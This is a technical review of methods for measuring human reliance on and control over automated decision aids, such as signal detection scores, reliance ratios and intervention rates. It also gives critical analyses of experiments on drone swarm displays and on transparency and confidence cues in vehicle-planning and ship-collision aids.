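### Judgement and willingness to accept

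Records of behaviour avoid some of these problems, but the simplest ones leave out important details. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often decisions agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing the advice. Agreement and switching rates don't account for whether the advice was right. Accuracy does, but it combines accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice into a single measure.

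Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, keeps these apart. Applied to advice, it needs two proportions:

H (hit rate) = correct recommendations accepted ÷ all correct recommendations

F (false alarm rate) = incorrect recommendations accepted ÷ all incorrect recommendations

The correct rejection rate is 1 − F. From H and F come two scores:

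d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Signal detection theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is, and that the operator accepts it if the impression passes some cut-off. Correct recommendations seem sounder on average than incorrect ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their averages, and it is zero for an operator who accepts correct and incorrect recommendations equally often. Bias, c, is the position of the cut-off, and a negative value means the operator leans towards accepting.

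Suppose an aid makes 200 recommendations, 150 right and 50 wrong. An operator uses it through a plain display, a richer display that shows more of the aid's reasoning, and a persuasive display that presents every recommendation with great confidence.

| | Plain display | Richer display | Persuasive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 150) | 120 | 135 | 140 |
| Incorrect recommendations refused (of 50) | 30 | 30 | 15 |
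| H | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| d′ | 1.095 | 1.535 | 0.977 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.51 | −1.01 |
| Decisions right | 75% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

For the plain display, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.095. With the richer display, z(H) rises to 1.282 and d′ to 1.535. Accuracy also rises, from 150 right decisions to 165, entirely because the operator accepts 15 more correct recommendations. The operator still refuses 30 of the 50 incorrect ones.

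This is a benefit because it halves disuse, but it is not what most people mean by better oversight. The operator became both better at telling good advice from bad and more willing to accept advice in general, and for incorrect advice the two changes cancelled out. Had c stayed at −0.29 while d′ rose to 1.535, the operator would have refused about 34 incorrect recommendations and accepted about 128 correct ones. This example is invented, but the pattern also occurs in real studies. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites two earlier studies of uncrewed vehicles in which greater transparency raised sensitivity, more through hits than through correct rejections.

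The persuasive display has the same fault as the delivery company's friendlier one. The operator catches only half as many errors as with the plain display, yet accuracy is higher. An operator who accepted everything without looking would be right 75% of the time, as often as the careful operator with the plain display.

A rise in trust is therefore not evidence of better oversight. Trust would probably rise with both the richer and the persuasive display, since the operator agrees with the aid more often in each case. A questionnaire would show similar improvements for both, although one display leaves the number of undetected errors at 20 and the other raises it to 35.

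Signal detection also has limits. The usual formulas assume that the two sets of impressions have the same bell-shaped spread. They also ignore consequences, so an error that delays a parcel counts as much as one that causes a collision. Precise estimates also require many errors. If an operator refuses 30 of 50 incorrect recommendations, the long-run refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. If a real planner makes one mistake in 100 reroutes, an experimenter would have to record 5,000 reroutes to see 50 mistakes. This is one reason why laboratory aids fail so often.

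At a minimum, a study can report results separately for right and wrong advice, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does. Explanations raised its overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

### What would the operator have decided alone?

An operator who accepts a correct reroute may have recognised that it was better than their own plan, or may have had the same plan already. To separate these cases, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. With answers that are simply right or wrong, this gives eight possible sequences. They discard the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell from those whom the person relied on. The rest give two ratios:

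Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice correct

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person keeps a correct answer ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice incorrect

Two hypothetical operators each accept 120 of 150 correct recommendations. Operator A would have chosen correctly alone in 110 cases and switches to the recommendation in 10 of the other 40, for a RAIR of 25%. Operator B would have chosen correctly alone in only 70 cases and switches in 50 of the other 80, for a RAIR of 62.5%. Both have a hit rate of 80%, but the advice corrected five times as many errors for B.

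Combining the two ratios would hide trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR, meaning that people took more correct advice but also gave up more of their own correct answers.

Discarding the cases of agreement is sensible in a study of persuasion, but in a study of safety it removes some of the most dangerous cases, in which the person and the system miss the same thing. Suppose the planner's map lacks the new crane and the operator does not know about it either. Both prefer the same route, and the drone hits the crane. The collision affects neither ratio because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out, reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice match.

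Raees and Papangelis found that researchers handle such cases in three ways. Under what they call the traditional view, used in 10 of the 22 studies, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance whatever the person thought at first. Another 10 followed Schemmer and colleagues and left the case out. The remaining two took a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology's influence helps or harms the decision, and classed a shared error as "detrimental reliance". The same behaviour could therefore produce different reported rates of appropriate reliance in two studies. The participants were rarely real operators, since 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers.

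### Relying too much, or in the wrong places

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI's advice from whether they follow it in the right cases. This distinction reconciles two findings that seem to conflict. In many experiments, people with an AI adviser do worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet most of their losses come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they rely on it too much.

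They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then compare four scores, counted in whatever payoff the task has:

- R∅, the baseline, is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- R, the benchmark, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the AI's answer and the person's in each case.
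- Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
- B is the real person's score.

With Δ = R − R∅, the most that combining person and AI could add, the losses are:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

Suppose the drone operator and the planner disagree about 100 reroutes, and exactly one of the two is right each time. In 70 cases the drone is over well-mapped streets, where the planner is right 90% of the time. In the other 30 it is near building sites, where the planner is right only 20% of the time. Always following the planner gives 63 + 6 = 69 right decisions (R∅). Following the planner over mapped streets and the operator near building sites gives 63 + 24 = 87 (R), so Δ is 18.

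The real operator follows the planner 80 times, in 60 of the mapped cases and 20 of the building-site cases, and can't tell good reroutes from bad within either area. The operator makes 67 right decisions (B), fewer than by always following the planner. With 80 acceptances, the best possible score is 81 (Rᵐ), reached by following the planner in all 70 mapped cases and 10 of the others. Reliance loss is 6 ÷ 18, or 0.33, and discrimination loss is 14 ÷ 18, or 0.78. A warning to trust the planner less would address the smaller loss, but to reduce the larger one, the operator needs to know that the planner is weak near building sites.

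Guo and colleagues found a similar split when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People over-relied on the AI, but nearly all of the loss came from poor discrimination between good and bad advice. The method also lets a researcher give a collision more weight than a delay. Its weak point is the benchmark R, because the researcher has to estimate how well the available information could separate good advice from bad. When every case is different, as with written documents, Guo and colleagues can only place R between a low and a high estimate.

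Both this method and RAIR require the person's own answer, which a drone operator working under management by exception normally doesn't give. Asking for the operator's plan before showing the planner's might make the operator think harder than usual, and the study would then measure more careful behavior than is normal in the control room. In an experiment that Guo and colleagues re-examined, Fogliato and colleagues compared people who predicted a defendant's risk of re-arrest before seeing advice with people who saw the advice at once. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy, which is mildly reassuring for short laboratory tasks.

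### From interventions to control

Accepting or refusing advice is only part of supervision. To measure control, researchers have to check whether the operator stepped in when necessary, in time, and with the intended result.

A count of interventions alone is not very informative, because a vigilant operator and a clumsy one could each cancel 20 reroutes. Verhagen sorts interventions by whether they were needed. In the design Verhagen studied, a firefighting robot makes routine decisions itself and passes morally sensitive ones to a person, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to reach a victim. Sometimes the robot wrongly fails to pass on a sensitive decision. If it makes 10 such errors and the operator intervenes in 8, the operator has made 80% of the needed interventions. If the operator also intervenes 12 times without need, only 8 of the 20 interventions, or 40%, were necessary.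 Verhagen calls the 80% a hit rate, but because it measures errors caught, it corresponds to the correct rejection rate in the drone example.

Two of the five experts Verhagen consulted thought that needless interventions matter little for human control, while missed ones matter a great deal. This view is plausible for moral decisions but less convincing for delivery drones, because an operator who cancels every reroute would score 100% on needed interventions and stop the service.

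Time to intervene is easy to log but can be misleading. A response time of 8 seconds is fast if the drone is a minute from the crane but too slow if it is 5 seconds away, so response time should be reported with the time available. Average response time also leaves out missed interventions, because they have no time to record. An operator who reacts to four problems in 5 seconds each and misses six others therefore has a better average than a colleague who catches nine in 9 seconds each.

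Finally, researchers can check whether the outcome matches what the operator intended. They need to record the intention beforehand, because people can easily adjust it in hindsight. The outcome also depends partly on luck, since a bad reroute may still miss the crane by a metre and a sound command may fail in a sudden gust. A stronger test would randomly assign operators different goals, such as saving battery or arriving on time, and check whether the flights differ accordingly. If they do not, the operators have little control, however many commands they issue.

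Meaningful human control is a more demanding idea that came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. The account Verhagen uses has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and cause.

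An existing method called the cascade approach puts numbers on tracing. An assessor scores four aspects on a six-point scale: who exerts operational control, how involved the human is, how well the human can understand and interact with the robot, and how well the human understands their moral responsibility. After the opening step, which takes the higher of the human's and the robot's scores, each step keeps the lowest score so far. Strength in one aspect therefore cannot make up for weakness in another. Verhagen illustrates this with two hypothetical operators:

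| | Overloaded operator | Inexperienced operator |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control (human / robot) | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Human involvement | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding of the robot | 4 | 2 |
| Ability to interact with the robot | 0 | 2 |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | 4 | 2 |
| **Final tracing score** | **0** | **2** |

The overloaded operator gets the lower final score but may be easier to help, because the problem lies in only one aspect. The experts therefore wanted to see every score, not just the final one. They also rejected any pass mark, because the scores are subjective and control is a matter of degree. To make the scores less subjective, Verhagen proposes adding SAGAT questions and intervention rates from several simulated missions. The proposal rests on a single 90-minute discussion among five experts, so the measure is best treated as an unvalidated design.

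The experts also warned against inferring control from results, because a person in full control can make a terrible decision and a robot that nobody controls can perform well. Results over many missions are better evidence, but it still matters why operators missed a decision, so Verhagen adds an interview after the simulation. If the robot sent too many messages, its designers should make it send fewer, but if the operators did not recognise a moral choice, they need training.

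## What happened when many factors were tested in one experiment?

Researchers who study how people supervise robot swarms have mostly changed one part of a system at a time, such as its display or its commands. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, a September 2020 preprint, Roundtree and colleagues combined two displays with two decision algorithms. They recorded dozens of measurements and assigned each to direct and indirect factors in their concept map. Their study is the most direct attempt so far to measure both kinds of factor together.

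### One operator and 800 drones

The operator supervised four collectives, each with 200 simulated drones and a hub as its base. Each collective had to find the most valuable site within 500 metres of its hub, move there, and then search again from there. The drones behaved like honeybees looking for a nest. Scouts explored, estimated the value of the sites they found, and returned to the hub to recruit others. When 30% of a collective favoured one site, the collective committed to it, and at 50% it started to move and the operator could no longer influence it. The best sites were close to the hub in easy problems and far away in hard ones.

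The operator had three commands:

- Investigate moves ten uncommitted drones, 5% of the collective, into support for a site. The operator can repeat it to add more.
- Abandon withdraws support from a site, which the collective then ignores. One command is enough, and the operator can cancel it.
- Decide makes the collective stop searching and move to a site. It works only if at least 30% of the collective already supports that site, and the operator cannot undo it.

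One of the two algorithms can choose a site even if the operator does nothing. Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, designed it to correct an older algorithm's bias towards nearby sites, which scouts find sooner and can check more quickly. In the older algorithm, the chance that a site's supporters recruit an uncommitted drone in the hub is

P = v × n ÷ N

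where v is the site's value (at most 1), n is the number of drones that support it and N is the size of the collective. Suppose a mediocre site 150 metres away, with a value of 0.7, has 40 supporters out of 200, and the best site, 350 metres away with a value of 1, has 20. The chances are 0.14 and 0.10, so the worse site pulls ahead. The newer algorithm multiplies P by the site's distance divided by the shortest possible distance. If that is 150 metres, the chances become 0.14 and 0.23, and the better site gains ground. Scouts from nearby sites also have to wait before they start recruiting.

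With the other algorithm, which depends on the operator, drones still find and evaluate sites but do not recruit each other. The operator has to build support for a site with investigate commands and then issue a decide command.

The individual display showed each of the 800 drones on a map, coloured by what it was doing. The abstract display showed one box per collective instead. The box's four quadrants represented drones that were uncommitted, favouring a site, committed or moving, and each quadrant grew brighter as more drones were in that state. Each site's icon showed its value in green and its support in blue. On both displays, a right-click opened a window with exact numbers.

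Twenty-eight people at Oregon State University used the individual display, and another 28 at Vanderbilt University used the abstract display. All 56 used both algorithms, and the analysis covers 12 decisions per person with each algorithm. About once a minute, they had to answer a question that tested their situation awareness, such as which collectives were investigating site 3 (perception) or whether support for site 1 would fall (projection).

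### From measurements to factors

Roundtree and colleagues listed in a set of tables which factors each measurement was supposed to reflect. Three of the rows read as follows:

| Measurement | Direct factors | Indirect factors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of situation-awareness questions answered correctly | Observability, performance, understanding | Effectiveness, predictability, situation awareness |
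| Interventions (abandoning a site with more than 10% support) | Directability, explainability, understanding, usability | Control, effectiveness, predictability, reliability |
| Time from a collective's commitment to the operator's decide command | Observability, understanding, usability | Effectiveness, predictability, situation awareness, timing |

These assignments are judgements, and a single number often reflects factors that could change in opposite directions. Frequent interventions, for example, could be a sign of good directability or poor reliability.

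Predictability appears in all three rows, but its measurements conflict. Operators answered more projection questions correctly with the self-deciding algorithm, which suggests that it was more predictable. With the operator-dependent algorithm, however, they issued the decide command sooner after a collective committed (about 35 seconds, compared with 40), which suggests that this algorithm was the more predictable one. Roundtree and colleagues acknowledge that the second result may be biased, because with that algorithm nothing happens until the operator decides.

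The assignments also vary between tables. Investigate commands, for example, count towards directability in the usability table but not in the performance table. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about the measurements, such as how often operators chose the best site, but much weaker evidence about the factors.

### The abstract display came out ahead

| | Self-deciding, individual display | Self-deciding, abstract display | Operator-dependent, individual display | Operator-dependent, abstract display |
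|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation-awareness questions correct | 65.3% | 89.9% | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Projection questions correct | 65.5% | 89.9% | 52.4% | 76.8% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 62.1 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 50.6 |
| Minutes per decision | 4.32 | 3.97 | 5.67 | 5.32 |
| Best site chosen | 75.0% | 88.4% | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Best site chosen, hard problems | 66.2% | 81.4% | 60.6% | 88.5% |

With the self-deciding algorithm, people answered about 8 of 12 questions correctly on the individual display and 11 of 12 on the abstract one. On the abstract display, they also chose the best site more often, by 13 percentage points with the self-deciding algorithm and 18 with the other, and took about 20 seconds less per decision.

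The workload results are less consistent. The abstract display had a lower overall workload score, but the difference was statistically significant only with the operator-dependent algorithm. With the self-deciding algorithm, people reported more mental demand on the abstract display, perhaps because they had to open windows to work out what a collective was doing. Frustration on the abstract display was lower with the self-deciding algorithm but higher with the operator-dependent one, although Roundtree and colleagues write that the abstract display caused less frustration.

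The two groups differed in more than their displays. They worked at different universities and on different computers, and the Vanderbilt group had more practice. The Vanderbilt group also completed a trial with the older, biased algorithm, so everyone in it had done two trials before the operator-dependent one, while the Oregon State group had done one. The Oregon State group always used the self-deciding algorithm first, but half of the Vanderbilt group had already completed a trial before using it.

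Confusion over labels also suggests that training played a part. People using the individual display often confused the Roman numerals that label collectives with the ordinary numbers that label sites. Both displays used both kinds of label, so drawing 800 drones does not obviously explain the confusion. Spatial ability does not explain the abstract display's advantage, since the Vanderbilt group scored slightly lower on a test of it (10.9 out of 24 against 12.4). The 25-point gap in situation awareness is probably too large to come from practice alone, but the experiment's design makes it impossible to tell how much of it the display caused.

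The abstract display was also more cluttered, even though it leaves out 800 drones. Roundtree and colleagues measured clutter as the share of the screen that objects cover. With the self-deciding algorithm, it averaged about 31% on the abstract display and 30% on the individual one. All the drones together cover only 2.5% of the screen, and each window with details of a site covers 1.6%, so two or three extra open windows were enough to make the abstract display more cluttered.

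Of the 24 questions that each person was asked across the two algorithms, 16 depended on numbers shown in those windows, so an operator who left them open could often read the answer from the screen. The result suggests that the icons alone gave operators too little information, and that keeping the numbers in view made the questions easier to answer. It does not mean that clutter helps. The comparison is also approximate, because the researchers did not know the size of the Vanderbilt screen and used the Oregon State dimensions for both.

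Roundtree and colleagues preferred the abstract display in their March 2020 paper, published in *Swarm Intelligence* in 2021, partly because people with different abilities performed about equally well on it. In the later analysis, spatial ability correlated with correct answers only on the individual display, and the correlation was weak (r between 0.15 and 0.27). The abstract display may have helped people with weaker spatial skills. But scores close to 90% leave little room for people to differ, which by itself tends to weaken correlations. The two papers use data from the same experiments, so their agreement is not a replication.

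### Faster decisions or better ones

On the abstract display, the self-deciding algorithm saved about 80 seconds per decision, but the operator-dependent one led to the best site slightly more often (312 of 336 decisions, against 297). On the individual display, there was practically no difference overall, though the self-deciding algorithm did slightly better on hard problems.

Even the difference on the abstract display is uncertain. Roundtree and colleagues found it statistically significant, but Cody and colleagues did not when they analysed the same group's decisions with a different test and more conditions. Participants always used the operator-dependent algorithm last, so they had more practice by then. The tests also treated 12 decisions by one person as if each came from a different person, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

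The number of tests adds to the problem. The researchers made 48 comparisons for clutter alone, comparing algorithms and displays at four levels of situation awareness and three moments around each question. If there were no real effects, about two of those comparisons would still be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and the preprint describes no correction for this. The large differences between displays in situation awareness would remain significant after a correction, but many of the smaller findings might not.

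Most of the correlations are too weak to support design advice. On hard problems with the self-deciding algorithm and the abstract display, people who issued more investigate commands chose the best site somewhat more often (r = 0.20, or about 4% of the variation). This does not show that issuing more commands improves a decision, because operators who take longer have more time both to issue commands and to find the best site.

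Earlier analyses had favoured the self-deciding algorithm and the abstract display, so Roundtree and colleagues expected the two together to do best. This combination gave the fastest decisions and the highest overall score on the questions, but the abstract display with the operator-dependent algorithm gave the lowest workload and the most correct choices. When operators used the abstract display with the self-deciding algorithm, 44% of the sites they abandoned were the best ones available, compared with 21% with the operator-dependent algorithm. These percentages are based on few events, because operators seldom used the command to abandon a site.

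Roundtree and colleagues conclude that designers cannot judge transparency by picking the best parts separately, because the parts affect one another. The advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. They did not test whether the display's benefit depended on the algorithm, and the abstract display did better on accuracy, speed and situation awareness with both algorithms. The results fit a simpler explanation, that the display helped with either algorithm and choosing between the algorithms meant trading speed against accuracy.

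### What the operators added

Cody and colleagues also ran two of the algorithms without an operator. Comparing these runs with the supervised ones shows what the operators contributed, which comparing displays cannot do. The share of correct choices is also a reasonable measure of control, because the experimenters had set the goal of finding the best site.

| Best site chosen | No operator | With operator |
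|---|---|---|
| Older algorithm, all problems | 52.1% | 78.6% |
| Older algorithm, hard problems | 6.8% | 56.3% |
| Self-deciding algorithm, all problems | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Self-deciding algorithm, hard problems | 64.0% | 81.4% |

Operators improved the performance of both algorithms. They slowed the older one on hard problems, where it tended to choose a poor nearby site too quickly, and sped up the newer one from 4.8 minutes per decision to 4.0. Success on hard problems with the older algorithm correlated strongly with the number of investigate commands the operator issued (r = 0.62). The correlation was much weaker with the newer algorithm, so a distracted operator would probably do less harm.

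The operators hardly noticed how different these two algorithms were. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding at 5.4 for the older one and 5.8 for the newer one, and their overall workload was almost the same. They answered at least 85% of the situation-awareness questions correctly with either algorithm. So they could report what a collective was doing without recognising that one algorithm systematically favoured nearby sites, which they would need to know to foresee its failures. Cody and colleagues suggest drawing arrows from each hub towards the sites it favours, so that operators could see the bias.

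Neither study measured trust. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that people who issued more commands may have trusted the collectives less, but they used no trust questionnaire and leave the question to later research. They also did not report a hit rate or a correct rejection rate. Both could have been calculated for the self-deciding algorithm, because the site a collective is moving towards is in effect a recommendation and the simulation records whether it is the right one. The closest substitute is the share of abandoned sites that were the best available, which covers only refusals.

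### The questionnaire ranks

At the end, participants ranked the algorithms by how well the collectives responded, how well the participants could choose the best site, and how well they understood the collectives' behaviour. The preprint's text and table conflict on these rankings for both the abstract and individual displays. In the table, where 1 is the best rank, the operator-dependent algorithm averages 3 for responsiveness and 1 for understanding on the abstract display. According to the text, participants ranked that algorithm highest for responsiveness and the self-deciding algorithm highest for understanding.

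The table's labels are probably right. Cody and colleagues interpret the same ranks for the abstract display as the labels indicate. People using the individual display also rated their understanding after each trial, on a scale where 7 was best. They gave the operator-dependent algorithm 5.9 and the self-deciding one 4.9, which agrees with the table and contradicts the text.

Even with the labels settled, the ranks for the abstract display look wrong. All 28 people gave the operator-dependent algorithm the same three ranks, and on every question they split exactly in half over the other two algorithms. Independent opinions would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. A recording error tied to the order of trials could produce it, because everyone used the operator-dependent algorithm last and half the group started with each of the other two. The ratings given after each trial are safer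 evidence of what people thought.

### Redesigning the abstract display

The same laboratory later tried to fix two faults, the reliance on windows and the habit of abandoning the best site. In *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations*, Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams (2024) tested two new versions of the abstract display on 25 people. Both versions put a progress bar on each hub to show how close the collective was to a decision, and marked abandoned sites with a red cross. Before the operator sent a command, the Simple version marked it as likely to help, hurt or make no difference. The Informed version used arrows to show how the command would change support for the leading site and the likelihood of choosing the best one.

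| | Earlier abstract display | Simple | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen | 88.4% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Minutes per decision | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Commands per decision | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Abandon commands per decision | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Share of abandoned sites that were the best | 43.6% | 6.9% | 13.2% |

The results for the earlier display come from the Vanderbilt experiment, not from a new control group, so differences between participants or procedures could account for some of the changes. The Simple and Informed versions are easier to compare because the same people used both. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions. On hard problems, the best site made up a larger share of the sites that operators abandoned when they used the Informed version, so the more detailed forecast did not keep them from abandoning the best site.

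Bhagat Smith and colleagues treat the drop from 44% to 7% and 13% as a substantial improvement. But operators of the new displays abandoned sites about ten times as often, mostly poor ones, which lowers the share of abandon commands that were mistakes even if the number of mistakes stays the same. Multiplying that share by the number of abandon commands gives roughly 4 wrongly abandoned best sites per 100 decisions on the earlier display, 7 on the Simple one and 17 on the Informed one. These estimates are rough because averages do not multiply exactly and the command counts leave out decisions in which the operator did nothing. They still suggest that the new displays made each abandon command more likely to be right but did not reduce how often operators abandoned the best site.

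## Does showing operators the system's state, reasoning and forecasts improve their oversight?

The swarm displays differed in several ways at once. Other researchers have kept the automation the same and varied only how much of its state, reasoning and forecasts people could see. In many of these experiments, people judge plans for a few uncrewed vehicles, much as the drone operator judges reroutes.

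### Adding reasons and forecasts to a plan

Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020) ran two similar experiments based on the SAT model. Participants defended a simulated base with land, sea and air vehicles. Software proposed plans, and participants had to choose the best one given the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the level 1 display showed only the basic plan, and fuller displays added levels 2 and 3 in turn. At level 3, for example, participants might see a warning that fog's effect on a vehicle's speed was unknown.

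In the earlier experiment, people accepted more correct plans and refused more incorrect ones as the display showed more. In the later one, a higher share of responses were correct. Workload did not rise in either, although people in one of them responded more slowly. These results are among the most encouraging for transparency because people in the earlier experiment handled both correct and incorrect plans better.

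The results don't show which kind of information helped, because each level again included the ones below it. All 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed compared cumulative levels like these.

The evidence is weaker when people only watch a system. In several experiments, participants looked out for threats while monitoring a simulated robot that travelled with an infantry squad. In one, information about hazards, constraints and uncertainty helped people understand what the robot was doing and predict what it would do next, but their gaze also rested longer on the display. Others found no gain in situation awareness, and there was little sign that the extra information helped people spot threats.

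### An aid that is right three times in four

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft ran a larger test at the University of Western Australia, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. On each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and the importance of each changed from mission to mission. Symbols on a map marked conditions such as rain, which affected a vehicle only if they lay on its path.

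An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and participants had 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B. Plan A was wrong on 25% of missions because the aid had overlooked a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. Participants knew the aid was only reasonably reliable, and they learned after each mission whether it had been right.

Each participant completed 100 missions with each of two displays. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the aid gave each capability. The high-transparency display also labelled each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each capability and showed the calculation as bar graphs. A symbol above a bar meant that the aid had accounted for that condition, and a number gave the size of the adjustment. An attentive participant could therefore find every error. For example, if the map showed rain on a vehicle's path but there was no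 rain symbol above its bar, the aid had not accounted for the rain.

Sixty-seven participants also saw a statement that the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation, and the other 64 did not.

| | No confidence statement, low transparency | No confidence statement, high transparency | Confidence statement, low transparency | Confidence statement, high transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
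| Correct recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Incorrect recommendations refused | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.9 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Usability (0–100) | 57 | 61 | 58 | 61 |

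Across the whole sample, high transparency improved every measure except the share of incorrect recommendations that people rejected, and it made people more inclined to agree with recommendations. Among those who saw confidence statements, the gains in speed and trust were not statistically significant.

Participants who saw no confidence statements received 75 good plans and 25 bad ones in 100 missions. With the fuller display, the average person accepted about 68 of the good plans instead of 64. Disuse (rejecting good plans) fell by almost 40%, while misuse (accepting bad ones) hardly changed, at about seven plans with either display.

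In 20 practice missions without the aid, which give a rough baseline, this group chose the right vehicle 84% of the time. With the aid, they did so about 82% of the time using the low-transparency display and about 86% using the high-transparency one. The aid therefore seems to have improved accuracy only slightly, and only when people could see its calculations. Even this comparison probably overstates the aid's benefit, because people had less experience during practice.

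### Why more good plans but no fewer bad ones

The way people check a plan may explain this pattern. When Plan A is right, the labels, bars and numbers usually agree with the map, and a quick look is enough to accept it. When Plan A is wrong, the graph still supports it, but relies on a wrong number. To find the mistake, a participant has to return to the map and compare the conditions one by one. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft similarly suggest in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that people may not process the extra information well enough to check the advice. They did not track where participants looked, so this remains a hypothesis.

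The stronger lean towards agreeing is not necessarily a mistake. For someone who wants as many right decisions as possible, signal detection theory gives a best value for the bias:

best c = ln(share of advice that is wrong ÷ share that is right) ÷ d′

Here the logarithm is ln(0.25 ÷ 0.75), or −1.10. Without confidence statements, the best c is therefore −0.61 for the low-transparency display and −0.50 for the high-transparency one. The actual values were −0.23 and −0.40. With both displays, people were too reluctant to agree with an aid that was usually right, but those who saw more of the aid's calculations came closer to the best bias.

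That formula treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If accepting a bad plan is three times as bad as refusing a good one, the share of wrong advice is multiplied by three, the logarithm becomes zero, and the best operator has no bias toward accepting or refusing. The fuller display would then have pushed people in the wrong direction. For the drone operator, a collision with a crane is far worse than three needless cancellations, so a display with this effect would need other safeguards.

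### Confidence statements

Participants who saw the confidence statements clearly used them, but did no better overall than those who did not see them. When the aid was "highly confident" rather than "somewhat confident", people accepted more correct recommendations (91% against 87%) but rejected fewer incorrect ones (64% against 74%). They also decided faster and reported less workload. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, hardly differed (1.80 against 1.87), but their bias toward accepting was stronger when the aid was "highly confident" (−0.53 against −0.23).

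People can learn from a confidence statement how often a certain kind of advice is wrong, but not which pieces of advice are wrong. Of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations, 45 were right and 5 were wrong. The label gave people a good reason to move their cut-off towards accepting, but they still had to check the map to find the five errors. On the "somewhat confident" missions, where 40% of the advice was wrong, people's bias (the position of their cut-off) almost exactly matched the best value of −0.22. On the "highly confident" missions the best value was −1.22, so people could have agreed much more often.

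For someone with a sensitivity of about 1.85, even using the best bias for each label would raise accuracy by less than two percentage points over using the single best bias for all missions.

There was no sign that low confidence prompted people to study the high-transparency display more closely when errors were likely, as the researchers had hoped. The shift between the two labels was about the same with either display.

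Confidence information can help more when the aid is sometimes worse than guessing. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for in-flight icing that was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw the current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. Some refused all low-confidence advice, which works well when so little of it is right, though it also means rejecting some correct advice. In the vehicle task, low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time, so always refusing it would have been a poor strategy.

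Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested showing an aid's confidence as a percentage instead of a label. Fifty-six students steered a simulated ship away from a collision with the help of an aid called Caskade, which recommended a left turn, a right turn or no change. Half of them saw how confident Caskade was. The percentages had no significant effect on trust, safety, or how often students followed correct advice (76% with them, 75% without) or wrong advice (61% with, 51% without).

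The percentages were rightly lower for harder problems, but they ranged only from 65% to 80%, while Caskade's turn recommendations were right about 59% of the time on the hardest problems and always right on the easiest. Taken literally, the percentages understated this difference. Participants in general followed the advice less on hard problems (64%) than on easy ones (81%). Pharmer and colleagues think participants had learned from feedback that Caskade made more mistakes on hard problems. If so, the percentages added little to what participants had already noticed.

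### When a fuller display replaces checking

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), people could check an automated aid's advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money. Mistakes cost more on some missions than on others, and when a mistake was expensive, people checked more and rejected more wrong advice. A more transparent display led them to check less and stopped them taking extra time over risky decisions, but it did not make their decisions more accurate.

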